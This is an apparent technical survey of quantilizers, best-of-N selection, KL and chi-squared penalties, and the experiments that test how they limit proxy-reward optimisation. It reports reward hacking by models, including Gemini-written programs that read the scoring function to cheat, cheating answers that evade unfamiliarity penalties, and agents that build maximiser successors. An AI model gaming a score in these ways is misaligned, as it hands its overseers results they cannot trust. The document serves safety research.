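$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim Z_\pi}[R(s)] - k\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

*R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, and *Z* is the share of time that a policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. The formula has the same form as the guarantee for a single choice, except that the largest ratio of the agent's time share to the human's replaces 1/*q*. In the worst case, the whole penalty is in the state where this ratio is largest.

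In the example of the trader with debts, suppose the human holds cash on 60% of days, holds shares without debt on 39% and is heavily in debt on 1%. The rewards for these positions are 0, 0.5 and 1, *k* is 0.02, and the agent can change position at any time.

| Policy | Average reward | Largest ratio of time shares | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the human | 0.21 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Shares on 97.5% of days, debt on 2.5% | 0.51 | 2.5 | 0.46 |
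| Always in debt | 1.00 | 100 | −1.00 |

The second policy has the best guarantee. The agent can follow it by borrowing on about one debt-free day in 390 and repaying as promptly as the human does. A quantilizer that applied a cutoff to each action would have followed the policy in the third row.

Kosoy proved that an agent can act optimally without remembering how it reached a state, although it may need to choose at random. If each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the agent can also use the same rule at every step.

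The algorithm is a *linear program*, which maximises a quantity subject to constraints that are all straight-line relationships. Its variables are the guarantee and the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The shares must sum to one and be consistent with how the agent can move between states. The agent must spend no time in states that the human never visits, and the guarantee must hold whichever state carries the penalty. Once the program has found the best shares, the agent's chance of taking an action in a state is that action's share of the time spent there. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the model, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

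The size of the model is still a serious obstacle. A world described by only 50 yes-or-no facts has about 10¹⁵ possible states. The designers also need to know how every action changes the state and how much time the human spends in each state. The ban on states the human never visits would stop a trading AI as soon as something new happened in the market, unless the designers group similar states together. Kosoy planned later work on agents that have to learn how their environment behaves, and on environments with infinitely many states.

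The method also requires a state to include everything that determines its penalty. If borrowing is harmful only when it happens three times in a month, each state has to record the number of recent loans. If the designers recorded the whole history, each state would be a partial plan, and limiting the ratio for every state would amount to limiting it for every plan. Quantilal control allows more than a limit on whole plans would because it assumes that much of the past doesn't matter.

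### Spreading the reward over many states

Everitt and colleagues approached long tasks without using a human distribution. Under their threshold rule, the agent picks a random state with a high displayed reward and stays there, but most real tasks can't be done by staying in one state. The obvious extension is to pick a random high-scoring policy instead.

Applying a cutoff to whole policies can fail badly. Suppose one state displays a false reward and there are 1,000 ways to go in and out of it, while only five policies earn a high reward legitimately. Over 99% of the high-scoring policies then depend on the false reward, so the agent is mostly choosing between different routes to it.

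Adding randomness to individual actions has the same weakness. In another example by Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and all the others lead to a false state that displays a reward of exactly 1. Softmax is a common method that makes higher-valued actions more likely without always choosing the best. When there are many actions, an agent using softmax spends nearly all its time in the false state. An agent that applies a threshold rule to the two states, rather than to the actions, goes to the honest state half the time. In the grid test with one, two and four goal tiles, softmax agents earned average true rewards of only 0.035, 0.074 and 0.111, far less than agents using the threshold rule at its best.

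The general agent therefore makes sure that each policy it samples gets its reward from multiple states. A state's contribution to a policy is the share of time the policy spends there, multiplied by the state's displayed reward. A set of *n* states *supports* a policy at level δ if each state contributes at least δ/*n*.

For example, suppose a policy cycles through four states, spending a quarter of its time in each. Two of the states show a reward of 1 and the other two show 0. Each rewarding state contributes 1/4, so together they support the policy at a level of 1/2.

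The agent estimates the value of every policy that uses a fixed rule in each state. It then chooses non-overlapping sets of states, each supporting one policy at level δ, to cover as many states as possible. Finally, it picks one of the covered states at random and follows the policy that state's set supports. Policies supported by more states are more likely to be chosen, because their rewards are less likely to all be false.

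If the sets cover *M* states and at most *m* of those display a false reward, the agent's average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{m}{M}\right)$$

Ten separate loops like the one above would cover 20 rewarding states. If one of these states is false, the agent is guaranteed an average of 0.5 × 19/20, or 0.475, compared with 0.5 from a loop with no false states.

The guarantee is much weaker when the agent has to travel to reach rewarding states. If it spends only a tenth of its time in them, δ can't be higher than 0.1. Everitt and colleagues expect this to be common, but point out that even a weak guarantee is better than the maximiser's. They also prove that without any assumptions about which rewards are false or how, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

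They offer the general agent only as a theoretical construction. With 100 states and four actions in each, there are about 10⁶⁰ fixed rules to evaluate. They leave open what to do when there are infinitely many states, when the agent can't see which state it is in, or when its own actions can change which rewards are false. The last gap is serious for a capable AI, which might tamper with a reward that was accurate when the designers checked it. The rule also counts states equally, so its result depends on how the designers divide the world into states.

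### Whether a quantilizer would build another quantilizer

Over a long task, an agent may get the chance to write software, train another model or change its own code. Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls an aspect of an agent's thinking reflectively stable if the agent, given a choice of successors, will build only ones that share it. An agent that wants only paperclips has a stable goal, because a successor with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Satisficing isn't stable, because a satisficer may build a maximiser instead of another satisficer.

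A quantilizer has a similar problem, because it ranks actions by expected proxy utility and a maximiser gets more of that than a quantilizer does. With the five trading options, a successor with a *q* of 0.2 averages 0.83, and a maximiser gets 1.00. Building a maximiser therefore ranks above building a quantilizer, and only the reference distribution makes the agent unlikely to choose it. If programmers with the same task would write a maximiser 2% of the time, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 could do so 20% of the time. With a *q* of 0.02 or less, it could do so every time.

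The 1/*q* bound still covers this choice, but only if the human's average hidden cost includes the effects of everything the programmers' maximisers later did. A recording that stops when the programmer finishes the code omits those effects.

A reference distribution of the actions of people working through a particular interface would rule out one version of the problem, in which the agent changes itself to stop quantilizing. Humans aren't quantilizers, so none of them ever took that action, and the agent gives it zero probability too. But people do build other agents, and if they build quantilizers and maximisers equally often, the sampling rule doesn't favour building a quantilizer.

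Successors also have to inherit the human reference distribution and the value of *q* along with the sampling rule. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that a desirable property can't generally be expected to persist on its own, and that researchers need to check whether the whole design persists. Suppose a successor keeps a *q* of 0.1 but learns its reference distribution from its predecessor's actions instead of from humans. It then chooses from the top tenth of the top tenth. If each later generation does the same, the density ratio grows tenfold every time and reaches ten billion after ten generations.

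Gillen's best guess at a remedy was to add an attainable-utility penalty for policies that gain much more power than a quantilizer should. That might catch a successor that quickly takes over a company, but it could miss one that gains power slowly. Gillen also saw the restricted agent as temporary. It would only have to stay stable long enough to help researchers find a more permanent way of making AI safe.

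A later result shows that quantilizing can be stable in principle. An agent that maximises the expected value of one utility function never strictly prefers to choose at random, because an average over several options can't exceed the best of them. If the agent can improve itself, it has no reason to keep the randomness. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* replaces the single utility function with an *infrafunction*, which can be thought of as a set of possible utility functions. The agent judges each policy by whichever function in the set gives it the lowest score.

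Suppose two plans look equally good, and the agent knows that one is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. Always choosing the same plan has a worst case of 0. Tossing a coin has an expected value of 0.5 whichever plan is the good one, so an agent that judges by the worst case prefers to toss the coin. It would want its successor to do the same, and it keeps choosing randomly however intelligent it becomes.

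A quantilizer corresponds to the set of all utility functions that differ from the proxy by no more than a certain average amount under the reference distribution. In the five-option example with a *k* of 0.0227, an agent that judges successors by their guaranteed true utility values the quantilizer with a *q* of 0.2 at 0.71. The maximiser has a density ratio of 200, so its guarantee is 1 − 200 × 0.0227, or −3.54, and the agent therefore builds the quantilizer.

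To be stable, an agent therefore has to care about the guarantee and apply it to everything its successor will do. An agent that mechanically samples from the top fraction of actions behaves the same way in a single choice, but it isn't stable. A stable agent also has to judge its whole policy in advance and then keep to it. Once the coin has landed, the chosen plan has a worst case of 0 again, so an agent that reasoned afresh would want another toss.

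In a discussion of the result, one participant raised two practical difficulties. The first is finding a reference distribution for which the average error is small. If the distribution is broad enough to include many capable policies, most of those at the very top may work by creating an optimiser, and the designers can't measure the error on such policies without running some of them. The second is computation, because a real agent needs a way to choose its next few actions without first working out the best policy for the rest of its existence.

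## Applying cutoffs to language models

Developers of language models already use a method that closely resembles the quantilizer, called *best-of-N*. The model writes *N* answers to the same prompt, a *reward model* scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The reward model is a second network trained on examples of which answers people prefer, so its score is a proxy utility. The language model's own answers serve as the reference distribution.

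To compare the two methods, give each possible answer a rank *u* from 0 to 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score lower. An answer of rank *u* wins if the other *N* − 1 draws all rank below it, which has a probability of *u* to the power *N* − 1, and it could be any one of the *N* draws. Its density ratio is therefore

$$N u^{N-1}$$

With ten draws, the top answer becomes ten times as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile about four times as likely, and the median answer about one-fiftieth as likely. Best-of-10 picks from the top tenth 65% of the time, while a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 always does. Best-of-N is a soft lower cutoff because answers become gradually less likely as their scores fall.

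Best-of-*N* makes no output more than *N* times as likely as it is in a single draw, so it causes at most *N* times the expected hidden harm. A quantilizer with the same cap achieves a higher average score. If scores follow a bell curve, best-of-10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 averages 1.75.

KL divergence reverses the comparison. The average of ln *u* over winning answers is −1/*N*, which gives

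$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula as an upper limit on the KL divergence, and it is exact if no two answers tie. Best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.40 nats, against 2.30 for the quantilizer. With 26 draws, best-of-N has about the same divergence as the quantilizer and averages 1.98 standard deviations above the mean. The better rule therefore depends on which measure of distance matters. KL divergence is also a poor guide to how strongly best-of-N selects. Going from 10 draws to 1,000 raises the divergence only from 1.4 to 5.9, but a rare harmful answer can then be 1,000 times as likely as in a single draw.

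### Where more draws start to hurt

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how true quality changes as selection gets stricter. It used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because having people judge every answer would have cost too much, and trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels. As selection against the proxy got stricter, the gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell.

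Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the turning point the *hacking threshold*. Beyond it, the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. To find it, the developers need the true quality, *r*(*u*), of a sample of answers at each rank. They can get this from a slower and more expensive judge. The best *N* then satisfies

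$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor 1 + *N* ln *u* is negative for low ranks and positive for high ones. With ten draws, it changes sign at about the 90th percentile. Increasing *N* shifts probability from answers below that rank to answers above it. When *N* is at the threshold, this shift no longer improves the average.

To see what tuning *N* can achieve, suppose an answer's true utility equals its percentile rank up to the 95th percentile, and every answer above that exploits the score and is worthless.

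| Rule | Average true utility |
|---|---|
| One random answer | 0.45 |
| Best-of-4, the best choice of *N* | 0.62 |
| Best-of-50 | 0.07 |
| Quantilizer with a *q* of 0.31, the best choice of *q* | 0.69 |
| Best-of-50 after discarding everything above the 95th percentile | 0.93 |

Stopping at four draws limits the damage, but the worthless answers are still the most likely to be chosen. The upper cutoff removes them, so the developers can draw as many answers as they like. But to set the cutoff, they have to know where the score fails, while to tune *N* they only need to see average quality go down.

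Khalaf and colleagues tested their method on 800 prompts, using 12,600 answers per prompt from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. They trained many smaller proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning found the peak in cases where true quality rose and then fell. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting ignored the proxy's score. In a more artificial test, they reversed the score's relationship to quality in only the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more draws, a tuned rule that spread its choice over several answers beat plain best-of-N by 10%.

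Their theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as *N* grows, whatever the true quality of each answer, is too general. Suppose answers have a true quality of 1 between the 30th and 80th percentiles and above the 99th, and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.51 with one draw, 0.57 with two, 0.20 with ten and 0.63 with a hundred, so it turns twice. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that the curve for best-of-N can't have more turns than the curve of average true quality by rank. A single peak is therefore guaranteed only if quality rises with rank and then falls.

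### Checking the answers that selection reaches

With 64 draws, about half of the winners come from the highest-scoring 1% of answers. A reward model can score nearly all answers accurately but still misscore the few most likely to be selected. Gui and colleagues propose a *tail calibration* test, which checks whether the highest-scoring answers are truly better than average. If they are worse, developers should limit *N*.

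Such failures were uncommon in their tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem in two sets of maths questions, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both question and answer, drawing more answers never caused a clear decline in the share of correct answers. When one of them, Tulu-3 8B, saw only the answer, that share peaked at four draws in the harder set. By 256 draws it had fallen by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 8.8. The missing question doesn't fully explain this, because the clear decline disappeared when they masked the question but kept the usual chat format.

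They also used a public collection with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 reward models and five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the eighth of answers ranked highest by the reward model was worse than average. All six were in code generation. Eurus-RM-7B did best with two draws and lost 5.9 points by 32. Three others did best with a single draw, so any selection made the code worse. By 32 draws, Starling-7B had lost 16.5 points, InternLM2-7B 17.1 and Nemotron-340B 7.6.

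In those six cases, using half the data to set a limit on *N* gained 9.2 points on the other half, compared with always using 32 draws. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which cases needed a limit almost as well as the new test did, but tail calibration has the advantage of showing which values of *N* are risky. Best-of-N depends mostly on the top 1/*N* of answers, so tail calibration can't show anything about more draws than were tested. For example, a test with 32 answers per prompt doesn't establish that 1,000 draws are safe.

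### Soft best-of-N

Instead of always taking the top answer, *soft best-of-N* chooses among the *N* answers at random and favours those with higher scores. It picks answer *i*, whose score is *r*ᵢ, with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\beta r_j}}$$

When β is 0, the choice is random, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. When β is 8, an answer that scores 0.9 is 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.8.

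If scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer's density ratio can exceed

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-\beta}}$$

and Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of this. With 100 draws and a β of 2, the cap is 6.9. With a million draws it is still only 7.4, whereas ordinary best-of-N would have a cap of a million. Extra computing power therefore can't turn the soft rule into a maximiser unless somebody also raises β. They find that the smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor.

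Under soft best-of-N, the highest-scoring answer is still the most likely to be chosen, so the method isn't an upper cutoff. In the example where the top 5% of answers are worthless, exponential weights give an average of at most 0.59, slightly less than best-of-4. The soft rule is more useful when errors are scattered among high scores, so that the answer with the second- or third-highest score is often better than the one with the highest.

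Other rules use different weights. Khalaf and colleagues' *best-of-Poisson* draws a random number of answers and keeps the best, which closely approximates exponential weighting with only one setting to choose. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the loss from ordinary best-of-N can grow in proportion to the square root of *N* times the reward model's typical error, and proposes weights that rise only in proportion to the score. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the weights for each prompt, selecting aggressively when top scores are rare and more cautiously when many answers score near the maximum. They report better results than any fixed rule on maths, multiple-choice and human-preference tests.

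Best-of-Tails needs no answers of known quality, which saves the work of collecting them, but the pattern of scores may not be enough to tell whether the scores are right. In Gui and colleagues' data, the spread of the top scores did worse than chance at predicting where a limit on *N* would help. The data lacked the information needed to test Best-of-Tails itself.

### Two kinds of upper cutoff

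*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) applied an upper cutoff to scores. The researchers asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to write programs for a cloud-scheduling task. Some of the programs searched the running code for the scoring function, used it to test several candidates, and submitted the best one. Programs that did this typically scored above 0.015, while the others scored about 0.01 at most, so the researchers discarded every program that scored above 0.015.

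The cutoff was reasonably placed because they had read the programs and found a gap between the scores of honest and cheating ones. It would still keep a cheating program that scored 0.009 and discard a brilliant honest one that scored 0.02. A stronger model might write such a program, so the developers would have to check the cutoff again for each new model.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) built a softer upper cutoff that penalizes unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so they subtract its prediction error from the reward model's score. This is *pessimistic selection*, which means judging an uncertain option by a low estimate of its value. An unusual answer can still be selected if its original score is high enough.

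Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct, first with the best number of answers per question and then with 512. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard contains a mixture of reasoning tasks.

| Test | Score only | Score minus unfamiliarity | Unfamiliarity only |
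|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K, but it helped on all three tests. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

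The last column shows that, on the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best, so the gain there came mostly from avoiding a bad score. The method also works only if cheating answers look strange. A familiar-looking one would escape the penalty, like the careful market manipulator who stays just under a percentile cutoff. Making the small network more accurate didn't help, because it then predicted unusual answers well too.

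### A robot that draws 75 plans

The same problem can affect physical actions. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In a simulation, the arm had to move objects without hitting obstacles or human hands. At each decision, π0.5 proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, a second simulation predicted their results, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress.

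The researchers added errors to the predictions, either by blurring the positions of objects by about 10 cm or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They ran each of 60 cases ten times for every combination of error type and number of draws.

| Setting | Draws | Safe completion | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, perfect predictions | 1 to 75 | 43.8% to 49.8% | 10.3% to 4.5% |
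| All cases, faulty predictions | 1 to 75 | 43.8% to 47.0% | 10.3% to 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm responds too strongly | 30 to 75 | 82% to 70% | 10% to 18% |
| Handing over a soda, blurred positions | 5 to 75 | 50% to 10% | 0% to 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm responds too weakly | 5 to 50 | 60% to 20% | 40% to 80% |

Averaged over all cases, more draws still helped a little when the predictions were faulty. Khattar and colleagues chose the last three rows because they show the effect strongly. The soda and banana rows are based on only ten runs per setting.

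A safety filter didn't solve the problem. With blurred positions, Khattar and colleagues kept only the movements that the simulation predicted to be safe, then chose the one that made the most progress. Unsafe decisions rose from 95 with 5 draws to 161 with 75, because a larger pool contained more movements that were dangerous but predicted to be safe. No filter that uses the same faulty predictions can detect these movements.

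With 75 draws, soft best-of-N modestly raised safe completion, from 48.7% to 53.0% when the arm responded too weakly and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. The best β differed between these two conditions. Changing the weights on safety and progress helped greatly in the hardest human-safety tasks but made results worse across the cases where the arm responded too weakly.

The robot also selects repeatedly. A run can include 40 decisions, so choosing from 75 options each time permits a density ratio of up to 75⁴⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, for the whole run.

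### Penalising divergence during training

Drawing many answers to every prompt is expensive. Developers can instead train the model to give high-scoring answers directly, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Under a KL penalty with weight $\lambda$, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and renormalises. Soft best-of-N with $\beta = 1/\lambda$ and unlimited draws gives the same distribution, so the KL penalty is another smooth alternative to a cutoff.

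Weakening the penalty quickly magnifies the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, the formula raises that answer's weight by a factor of $e^{0.5/\lambda}$. The factor is 2.7 when λ is 0.5, 148 when λ is 0.1, and about 22,000 when λ is 0.05. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the shortfall from using a proxy can grow exponentially in this way. Averaging several reward models reduces the shortfall if their errors cancel out, but errors they all share remain.

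They also calculated the largest possible gain in score for each amount of divergence. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-N came close to this limit. Three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well short, though training saves computation when the model is later used. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, adding a KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in true quality over stopping training at the same divergence.

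How much divergence to allow depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model this as picking the best of many bell-curve values from a limited number of comparisons. With *M* comparisons and a divergence budget of *K*, the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

A budget much larger than ln *M* adds risk without any gain, so collecting ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. In tests with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

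### When errors are heavy-tailed

A small divergence can still allow a large error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a score is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence from that model. The policy almost always copies the reference model but very occasionally produces an answer with an enormous score.

Suppose an answer's error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*². The policy raises that probability to 10/*t*, which adds at least 10 to the average score however large *t* is.

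| *t* | Original chance | New chance | KL divergence | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10⁷ |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000002 | 10¹⁰ |

If scores followed a normal distribution, raising their average by 10 standard deviations would require a KL divergence of 50 nats. Here the required divergence approaches zero, because it depends only on the logarithm of the density ratio and the policy seldom gives the extreme answers. If true utility is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so users gain almost nothing from the higher score.

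A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 couldn't do this, because it limits every density ratio to 10. If *q* is very small, however, selection is so strict that true utility can return to its starting level when the score has heavy-tailed errors.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit. They consider failure more likely if developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as some do. Once the score is very high, a policy can make its rare cheating more extreme and offset this by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall. Capping the score prevents unlimited gains from more extreme cheating.

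To see which case applies, they examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked close to a bell curve, though Starling's distribution for random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for token strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score, which is too little to make cheating this way worth the divergence.

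This is good evidence that these two models don't have the problem, but both are small by current standards, and the researchers measured scores rather than errors.

Later work has looked for penalties that can handle heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which gives weights that grow as a power of the score instead of exponentially. It proves that a fixed budget then limits the average score. The proof covers some tails heavier than exponential, but not tails as heavy as those in the table above. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) gives guarantees for learning with a KL penalty and an imperfect model of the reward, but lists heavy-tailed errors as an open problem.

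### Measuring distance differently

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend *chi-squared divergence* (χ²), which is the average density ratio over the agent's own choices, minus one. An answer that has become 10,000 times as likely counts as 10,000 in this average, while KL divergence counts it as 9.2. χ² is about 100 in all three rows of the last table, so a χ² penalty would detect what a KL penalty misses. χ² can also fail if the tail is heavier still. If the chance of an error above *t* were one in *t* to the power 1.5, χ² would also shrink towards zero as *t* grew.

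They call a score a proxy if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. If Δ is a change in average from the reference policy and σ a standard deviation under it, they prove that

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

For the five trading options, *r* is 0.93, and a quantilizer that keeps whole options has a χ² of 1/*q* − 1.

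| *q* | χ² | Guaranteed true utility | Actual true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 0.04 | 24 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.005 | 199 | −0.81 | 0.10 |

The guarantee is highest at the *q* that is actually best, even though the calculation uses only averages, spreads and a correlation. These are hard to measure when disasters are rare. If fake orders cause a crash worth −100, the correlation is −0.11 and the guarantee no longer applies. But a sample of 100 human actions has a 61% chance of containing no fake orders, and the correlation estimated from such a sample would still be above 0.9.

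Laidlaw and colleagues' other change, for tasks with many steps, is to compare how often the agent and the reference policy reach each combination of situation and action. This resembles limiting the time spent in each state. Developers usually compare the actions the two policies choose in each situation, but small differences in actions can have large effects over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

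They tested both changes with five training runs per setting. Higher numbers are better, and the units differ between rows.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
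| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

For the chatbot, the two ways of comparing behaviour are equivalent because each answer is a single choice, and the gain from χ² is small. The difference is much larger in glucose control, where the usual penalty did slightly worse than no training. Language models that work for hours with software tools are more like glucose control than the chatbot. These results use the best penalty strength in each column, which the researchers could identify only because they had the true reward.

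### Choosing between a cut, soft selection and a penalty

A developer who uses someone else's model through an online service can usually only select among finished answers. A developer who can train the model has to weigh paying once for a large training run against paying to generate *N* answers for every request.

A hard upper cutoff is the best choice when people have examined outputs on both sides of it and found a clear gap, as in the cloud-scheduling task. Developers should keep auditing the discarded outputs, because the cutoff is too low if some of them are good. If accepted scores bunch just below the cutoff, that suggests the system has learned where it is. When there is no obvious gap, limiting *N* is safer than guessing a cutoff, and *N* is too large if audited winners get worse as their scores rise.

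Soft selection works well when a score is informative overall but has scattered errors near the top. Khalaf and colleagues show that at the best β, score and true quality are uncorrelated among the answers the rule selects. A negative correlation in an audit therefore means β is too high, while a clearly positive one means the rule is leaving useful information in the score unused. The developers should repeat the audit for each kind of task, since the best β for the robot was different for each kind of error.

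A penalty doesn't produce a list of rejected candidates, so the developers have to monitor the trained model itself. One danger sign is an average score that rises while the median stays flat, because the gain must then come from a few outputs. In the second row of the heavy-tail table, the model cheats only once in 100,000 answers, so an audit of 1,000 random answers would almost certainly miss the cheating. The developers should instead read the highest-scoring outputs from the whole training run, along with those whose density ratios have risen most.

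## Checking whether performance stays near human level

A restricted system should work about as well as a good human professional. Nobody will use a system that does much worse, and people may no longer be able to judge the work of one that does much better. To check this, designers first need to decide what to compare, because "near human level" can mean several things.

| What designers compare | Example for a trading AI | Does a quantilizer limit it? |
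|---|---|---|
| Quality of one action | Whether a good trader might make this trade | Yes |
| Quality of a finished task | The result of a year's trading | Only if the cutoff applies to whole plans |
| Speed | Decisions per minute | No |
| Total output | All the trades that all the copies make in a year | No |

### A one-in-a-thousand human

Gillen roughly interprets a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.001 as acting like a one-in-a-thousand human. Such people are impressive but familiar, since a city of a million has about a thousand of them.

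The comparison depends on what the reference distribution describes. If it describes one person's working days, the quantilizer performs as well as that person does on their best day in about four years. If it describes a day's work by each of many people, the top thousandth includes work by very skilled people and by less skilled people who happened to have an excellent idea.

Suppose lasting skill and the day's inspiration contribute equally to performance, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best thousandth of days then average about 4.8 points above the mean, of which 2.4 come from skill. About one person in 115 is that skilled. But the quantilizer draws every day from that best thousandth, so its long-run average is also 4.8, which only about one person in a million is skilled enough to match.

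Speed and copying widen the gap between a system and a human, even if every decision the system makes is one the human might have made. A trader who takes ten minutes over each decision and works eight hours a day makes 48 decisions a day. A system that decides once a second around the clock makes 86,400, and a thousand copies make 86.4 million, which is 1.8 million times as many as the trader. Making more decisions helps less when the work has to wait for something else. A thousand copies can't shorten a clinical trial that follows patients for two years, but they could search a lot of software for security holes.

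Copies can also get around the limit on quality. If a thousand copies each propose a plan from the top thousandth, and another program picks the highest-scoring proposal, the chosen plan is roughly in the top millionth. The limit therefore has to cover the whole arrangement, including any program or person that selects among the copies' work.

### Three games with a misleading score

Carey ran an early test of quantilizers in 2019 on three simulated tasks that researchers often use to train agents. In each task, Carey gave the agents a misleading score and used the true reward only to judge the results.

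| Task | Human recordings | Score the agents saw | True reward | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Higher for finishing in fewer steps | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
| Hopper: make a simulated robot hop | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Length of the run plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
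| Video Pinball | 380 | The game's own score | The game's score, minus a penalty for time the ball spends between the upper bumpers | Trapped the ball there, where it bounced indefinitely |

Carey played Mountain Car by hand, recorded the Hopper runs with a student volunteer and took the pinball games from a public collection. The imitator was a neural network that learned to copy all the recordings for a task. Each quantilizer learned to copy only the recordings with the highest misleading scores, so the cutoff applied to whole recordings, not single actions. The maximisers were reinforcement learning programs, a different one for each task. The description of the method gives values of *q* from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each.

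In all three tasks, the maximiser got a high score but a low true reward, and the quantilizers got a higher true reward. In Hopper, the quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 also did much better than the imitator, but those with a larger *q* were hardly any better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

In theory, pinball should have gone best, because it was the only task where any hidden surprises would be bad. Hopper may have gone better because people who leaned forward also tended to hop better, so selecting runs for forward lean also selected good ones. In Mountain Car, a driver who lingers on the right-hand slope can outscore one who finishes quickly, so the top-scoring recordings may have included slow ones.

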